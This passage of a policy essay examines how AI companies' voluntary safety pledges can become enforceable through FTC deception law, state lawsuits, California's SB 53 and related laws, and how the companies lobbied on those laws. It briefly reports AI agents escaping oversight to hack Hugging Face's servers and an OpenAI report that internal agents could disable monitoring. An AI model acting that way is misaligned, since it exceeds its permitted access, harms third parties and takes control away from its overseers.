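The accord has not stopped lawmaking so far. Crowell & Moring points to a bill in Congress with many of the same principles, and to California laws signed in October that create a process for validating AI auditors. Nobody can know whether legislators would have done more without the accord.

A law could also reach companies that never volunteered. An earlier Trump scheme let developers choose whether to submit their models for government review before release, and Just Security pointed out that a voluntary system cannot bind "the developer who would rather not be bound". Even if the six signatories kept every promise in the accord, a seventh company could train an equally powerful model with no auditor.

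## Laws that make promises binding, and how the companies lobbied on them

The White House accord carries no penalty, but a company that breaks a public promise can still end up in court. American consumer protection law applies to businesses that mislead the public on any subject. Since January 2026, California has also required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The companies lobbied over laws of this kind while publicly asking for regulation, so their lobbying helps show how sincere those requests were.

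### When a broken promise counts as deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans companies from deceiving consumers. According to Mondaq's *The FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026), a claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and is material, meaning it matters to the consumer's decision. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

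A law firm's commentary, *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary*, applies this to the 2023 White House commitments. Senior people from seven companies publicly affirmed eight principles at the White House, so the FTC could challenge their statements if they proved false or misleading. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the FTC, thinks the agency could enforce the 2026 accord the same way. Aalok Mehta, the former Google policy lead who expects the companies to comply, also points out that federal regulators can act on broken promises.

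A voluntary statement would become enforceable roughly like this:

1. A company tells the public something definite, such as that an outside auditor checks its safety controls.
2. The FTC uses subpoenas to find out whether that is true.
3. It argues that reasonable customers would have believed the claim and cared about it.
4. The company usually settles by accepting a consent order, which forbids it to repeat the deception and often requires outside audits. Such orders normally last 20 years.
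5. If the company breaks the order, a court can fine it more than $50,000 per violation.

The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception, so a first case mainly replaces a voluntary promise with a binding one.

Many AI pledges would fail at the third step. No reasonable customer relies on a commitment to "a better future for humanity", and lawyers dismiss such claims as puffery. The accord is a harder case because it mixes beliefs with commitments, but a company that missed the December deadline for hiring an auditor could hardly call that promise puffery. Materiality depends on the customer. Someone who uses a chatbot to write birthday messages may not care who audits the developer, but a bank that lets an AI agent into its systems surely does.

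Deception law also does little to stop a company from openly changing its promises. Google deleted its list of forbidden applications and Anthropic rewrote its policy on pausing, and neither company misdescribed its current rules in doing so. The FTC would have a stronger case against a company that left the old promise on its website and ignored it.

### How far the FTC will go

A change of government can also end a consent order. In 2024 the FTC settled with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews, and barred it from selling any service that generates reviews. The agency's two remaining commissioners cancelled the order in December 2025, saying it "unduly burdens" AI innovation (Bensur, 2026, *FTC Sets Aside Rytr LLC Final Order*). One of them, chairman Andrew Ferguson, had dissented from the original settlement.

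Rytr's offence, however, was selling a tool that its customers might misuse, which is different from breaking a safety promise. According to Krawiec (2026), in *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence*, the agency has retreated from cases about how AI products could be misused but still pursues companies that make false claims about their products. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) described the same division in August. A developer that lied about its safety testing would be making the kind of false claim that the FTC still pursues.

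The FTC opened an investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported that the investigation covers unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers. In mid-October the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for marketing materials and documents about security incidents and safeguards, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Investigators will therefore be able to compare what the companies claimed with what happened.

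When the news broke, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). Ferguson also belongs to the White House's AI task force, so he may have to decide whether companies working with his own administration deceived the public.

### The states go first

State attorneys general have nearly the same powers over deception, and they have moved faster. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, the first state to do so. Its attorney general's office accused the company of "falsely assuring users" that ChatGPT was safe.

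On 14 October eight more states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. All eight relied on consumer protection laws and accused the company of misleading parents about dangers to children. TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* reported that Arkansas also wants to restrict advanced AI testing and work on self-improving models until OpenAI has better safeguards. Arizona argues that OpenAI has moved away from its public-interest mission, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). Consumer law may therefore let a state with no power over OpenAI's charitable assets raise the company's mission in court. OpenAI replied that "no system is perfect", and that it had introduced protections for different age groups and would keep improving them.

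California's case, filed on 16 November, is the one most directly about AI safety pledges. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight, while missing or ignoring signs that its agents had escaped before they attacked Hugging Face (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that he calls the company's safety promises deceptive and wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he objects to. Bonta also claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community, which he could have argued even if the company had never promised anything.

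An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports about the breach, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office. Bonta disputes that OpenAI worked constructively with his office. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the complaint, which describes OpenAI's response to Bonta's subpoenas as "self-serving blog posts", public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

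All these cases are at an early stage, and the allegations are unproven. Bonta relies partly on problems that OpenAI itself disclosed, including its October report that agents inside the company could disable monitoring. A rival reading his complaint might conclude that it is safer to disclose less. Courts can reduce that incentive by treating concealment as worse than an honest report of a failure.

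### What California's SB 53 requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) deals directly with safety promises. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047, a stronger bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener.

The statute defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. A large frontier developer must:

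- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it;
- review the framework every year, and publish any material change within 30 days with a justification;
- publish a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks and of any part outsiders played in it;
- report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days;
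- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its own framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A large developer that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious the violation is. Only the attorney general can sue to recover the penalty.

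The law doesn't prescribe what a company must do about each risk. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, written with a dozen colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment, explains the approach. Companies know most about their models, so the law leaves them to design their own precautions, while the state gathers evidence and checks their claims. They regard it as a first step that should help legislators write better laws later. (One of the writers now works for Anthropic and one of the project's advisers for OpenAI, though both moved after contributing.)

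The first large incident showed how narrow SB 53 is. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the state said the attack did not meet the law's threshold for reporting. Most incidents that developers must report under the law involve death, injury or a catastrophe, and this one involved another company's servers. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed the original bill. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) had already described SB 53 as having lost safety and liability provisions after the industry lobbied against them.

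### Did GPT-5.3-Codex break the law?

A watchdog group made the first prominent allegation under SB 53 within six weeks after the law took effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's frontier safety framework.

OpenAI's framework requires models with high cyber risk to have safeguards meant to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, which had organised an open letter about OpenAI's restructuring the year before, said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release. The group argued that OpenAI had therefore broken the law, which obliges the company to follow its own framework.

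*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report released with GPT-5.3-Codex. According to the safety report, a developer needs the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed the model lacked that autonomy.

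| Question | The Midas Project | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the safeguards? | High cyber risk | High cyber risk together with long-range autonomy |
| Does the model have long-range autonomy? | OpenAI cannot rule it out | No, according to substitute tests and its experts |
| Did the framework require the safeguards? | Yes | No |

OpenAI must be right about both of the first two rows, since the safeguards would be required if it had misread the text or if the model did have long-range autonomy. On the first, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said after reading the documents that he did not find the wording ambiguous. On the second, OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on measures it thought could stand in for one. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led global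 rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

The group's best argument is that OpenAI could have corrected the sentence before it released the model. SB 53 lets a company amend its framework whenever it likes, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. OpenAI instead explained the sentence in the same report that relied on that explanation. A judge might still hesitate to penalise a reading that the text allows. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little of companies, which choose their own plans and may change them.

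The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No court has ruled on the allegation, so OpenAI's reading of its framework stands in practice, although no one has been required to accept it.

The largest penalty, $1 million per violation, would have been small for the companies covered. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much every 26 minutes, and for a company at the law's threshold of $500 million, it is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Several violations could cost more, and an investigation would give the state access to internal documents, which a company with something to hide may fear more than the fine.

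### New York and Illinois

Two other states have followed California. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws, which all emphasize transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. If a company publishes one framework for the whole country, attorneys general in several states may be able to enforce it.

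### Does liability make companies promise less?

A company that can be punished for breaking a promise has a reason to promise less. Under deception law, the safest course is to make no pledges, because the FTC cannot prosecute a company for breaking a pledge it never made. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, but it allows them to write an undemanding one.

Some companies appear to be keeping their commitments flexible. Fifty-four days after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause. The law allowed this because Anthropic published the new policy with its reasons. OpenAI adopted the narrower reading of its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Neither case proves that liability was the cause, and the reasons Anthropic gave would have applied without California's law.

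The fines are probably too small to have had this effect by themselves. In the example from the first section, a pledge brought a company goodwill worth $3 million. If a careful company thinks it has a 10% chance of breaking the pledge by accident, a $1 million fine would cost it $100,000 on average, so it still gains by making the pledge. A $50 million fine would cost it $5 million on average, so it would do better to say nothing or use vaguer words. A legislature that sets fines high enough to deter careless companies therefore also has to specify what a framework must contain, or careful companies will keep theirs vague. Ziosi's report lists how much detail to demand among the choices California still has to make.

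Having fewer promises may not be much of a loss. If companies withdraw pledges they never expected to keep, outsiders can put more trust in the ones that remain.

### Calls for regulation

The heads of these companies have asked for regulation many times. In May 2023 Altman proposed to the US Senate that a new agency license the most capable AI models. That September, Senator Chuck Schumer invited technology leaders, including Altman, Pichai and Zuckerberg, to a closed meeting. Schumer reported that everyone in the room raised a hand when he asked whether the government should play a role in regulating AI. Amodei has repeatedly called for mandatory transparency.

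A company gives up nothing by making a public pledge. Its position on a bill is a better test of its sincerity, because supporting the bill makes it more likely that the company will have to obey it.

TIME reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI Act. In a paper sent to officials in September 2022, the company argued against classifying general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk, a classification that would have brought strict requirements on record-keeping and human oversight. The version that the European Parliament approved did not classify them that way. Google and Microsoft had also lobbied for lighter duties on large AI providers, according to TIME.

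OpenAI told TIME that policymakers had asked for its views. Its argument was reasonable, since the danger of a general-purpose model depends a good deal on what people use it for. The company also wrote its paper eight months before Altman testified to the Senate, so the paper did not go back on anything he said there. Altman's own conduct that spring is harder to defend. Within days of asking senators for a licensing agency, he said OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, though he soon withdrew the threat. In 2025 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for complying with the Act, but Meta refused.

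### What each company did about American bills

The four companies' records on American legislation differ more than their speeches do.

| Proposal | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | Opposed | Asked for changes, then gave cautious support | Opposed | Opposed |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead | Endorsed it before it passed | No endorsement before it passed | No endorsement before it passed |
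| RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | Welcomed it after the governor signed it | Welcomed it after the governor signed it | No endorsement | Belonged to an alliance that campaigned against it |
| Overriding state AI laws (2025) | Asked the White House for it | Opposed a ten-year ban on state laws | In favour | In favour |

SB 1047 would have made developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train write safety plans and be able to shut the models down, and it would have let the attorney general sue over serious harm. OpenAI objected that the federal government should make such rules, and that the bill could drive engineers and companies out of California. Anthropic at first wanted legislators to drop most of the enforcement that could happen before any harm. After they made some of the changes it wanted, Amodei told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he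 was not certain. Critics could fairly say that Anthropic helped to weaken the bill, though its lukewarm support was still more than the other three companies offered.

The argument over pre-emption, or overriding state laws, matters because Congress has not passed a comparable law. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to protect developers from the growing number of state rules in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Soon afterwards Congress considered a ten-year ban on states enforcing their AI laws. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Google and Meta, among others, pressed the Senate to approve the ban. Amodei opposed it in the New York Times as too blunt and asked for a federal transparency standard. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposed ban, according to Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*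 (2026).

If the ban had survived, California might never have been able to enforce SB 53. Bonta opposed the ban and two later attempts to stop states from regulating AI. State officials who want federal rules evidently do not think they have to give up their own first, since in September 2026 he and attorneys general from both parties also asked Congress to regulate large AI models and their developers immediately, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026).

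### Money for elections

Political donations are harder to explain away than a letter about a bill, because donors expect them to change who writes the laws. Leading the Future, the super PAC that Ron Conway also backs, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Brockman and his wife gave it $25 million that year. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. A month after the PAC targeted him, OpenAI welcomed the act as a step in the right direction.

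OpenAI has said that it does not fund super PACs itself, and Brockman is free to spend his own money. But he is the company's president, and a legislator deciding whether to oppose OpenAI will notice his donations as well as its press releases.

Meta set up political groups in 2025, including one for California, to support candidates friendly to the AI industry. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards and opposes overriding state laws without a strong federal standard to replace them.

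Anthropic's donation is stronger evidence that it wants regulation than most of its statements are, because a company that wanted no rules would be unlikely to pay to elect people who will write them. However, Anthropic already publishes most of what these laws require, so it would spend less than its rivals on complying. The donation is consistent with both sincere worry and a wish to make competitors bear costs that Anthropic already bears.

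### Wanting rules without wanting every bill

All four companies can reply, correctly, that supporting regulation does not oblige them to support every bill. A bill can be badly drafted, and 50 different state definitions of a frontier model would add a lot of paperwork while doing little for safety. A company could also sincerely believe that only the federal government has the expertise to assess how useful a model would be for building weapons. OpenAI and Google have argued for national rules for years.

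A company that opposes one bill may have found a flaw in it, but that explanation becomes less convincing each time the company uses it. If it opposes every bill with a chance of passing and supports only laws that do not exist yet, it behaves just like a company that wants no regulation. One way to test whether it would accept regulation is to ask it for the text of a law it would support, and then see whether it lobbies for that text when a legislator introduces it. Anthropic did something close to this with SB 53, though the law required little that the company was not already doing.

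The lobbying on SB 1047 and SB 53 gives little support to the suspicion that AI executives ask for rules to keep out smaller competitors. Both bills exempted small developers, so neither would have been much use for that. OpenAI, Google and Meta mostly opposed the bills or tried to lighten their own duties, as companies do when they simply dislike being regulated. If they had wanted a barrier, they would at least have tried to extend the bills to start-ups. The suspicion fits Altman's licensing proposal better, because a start-up would find it harder than OpenAI to obtain a licence.

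In September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. In 2025 it had asked for voluntary cooperation. Attorneys general were already investigating the company, so it had more to gain than before from a single federal standard, especially one that replaced state laws. OpenAI could show that it wants the rules for their own sake by supporting a national law that lets states keep stricter rules, or by agreeing that state laws should stay in force until Congress passes a law at least as strong.
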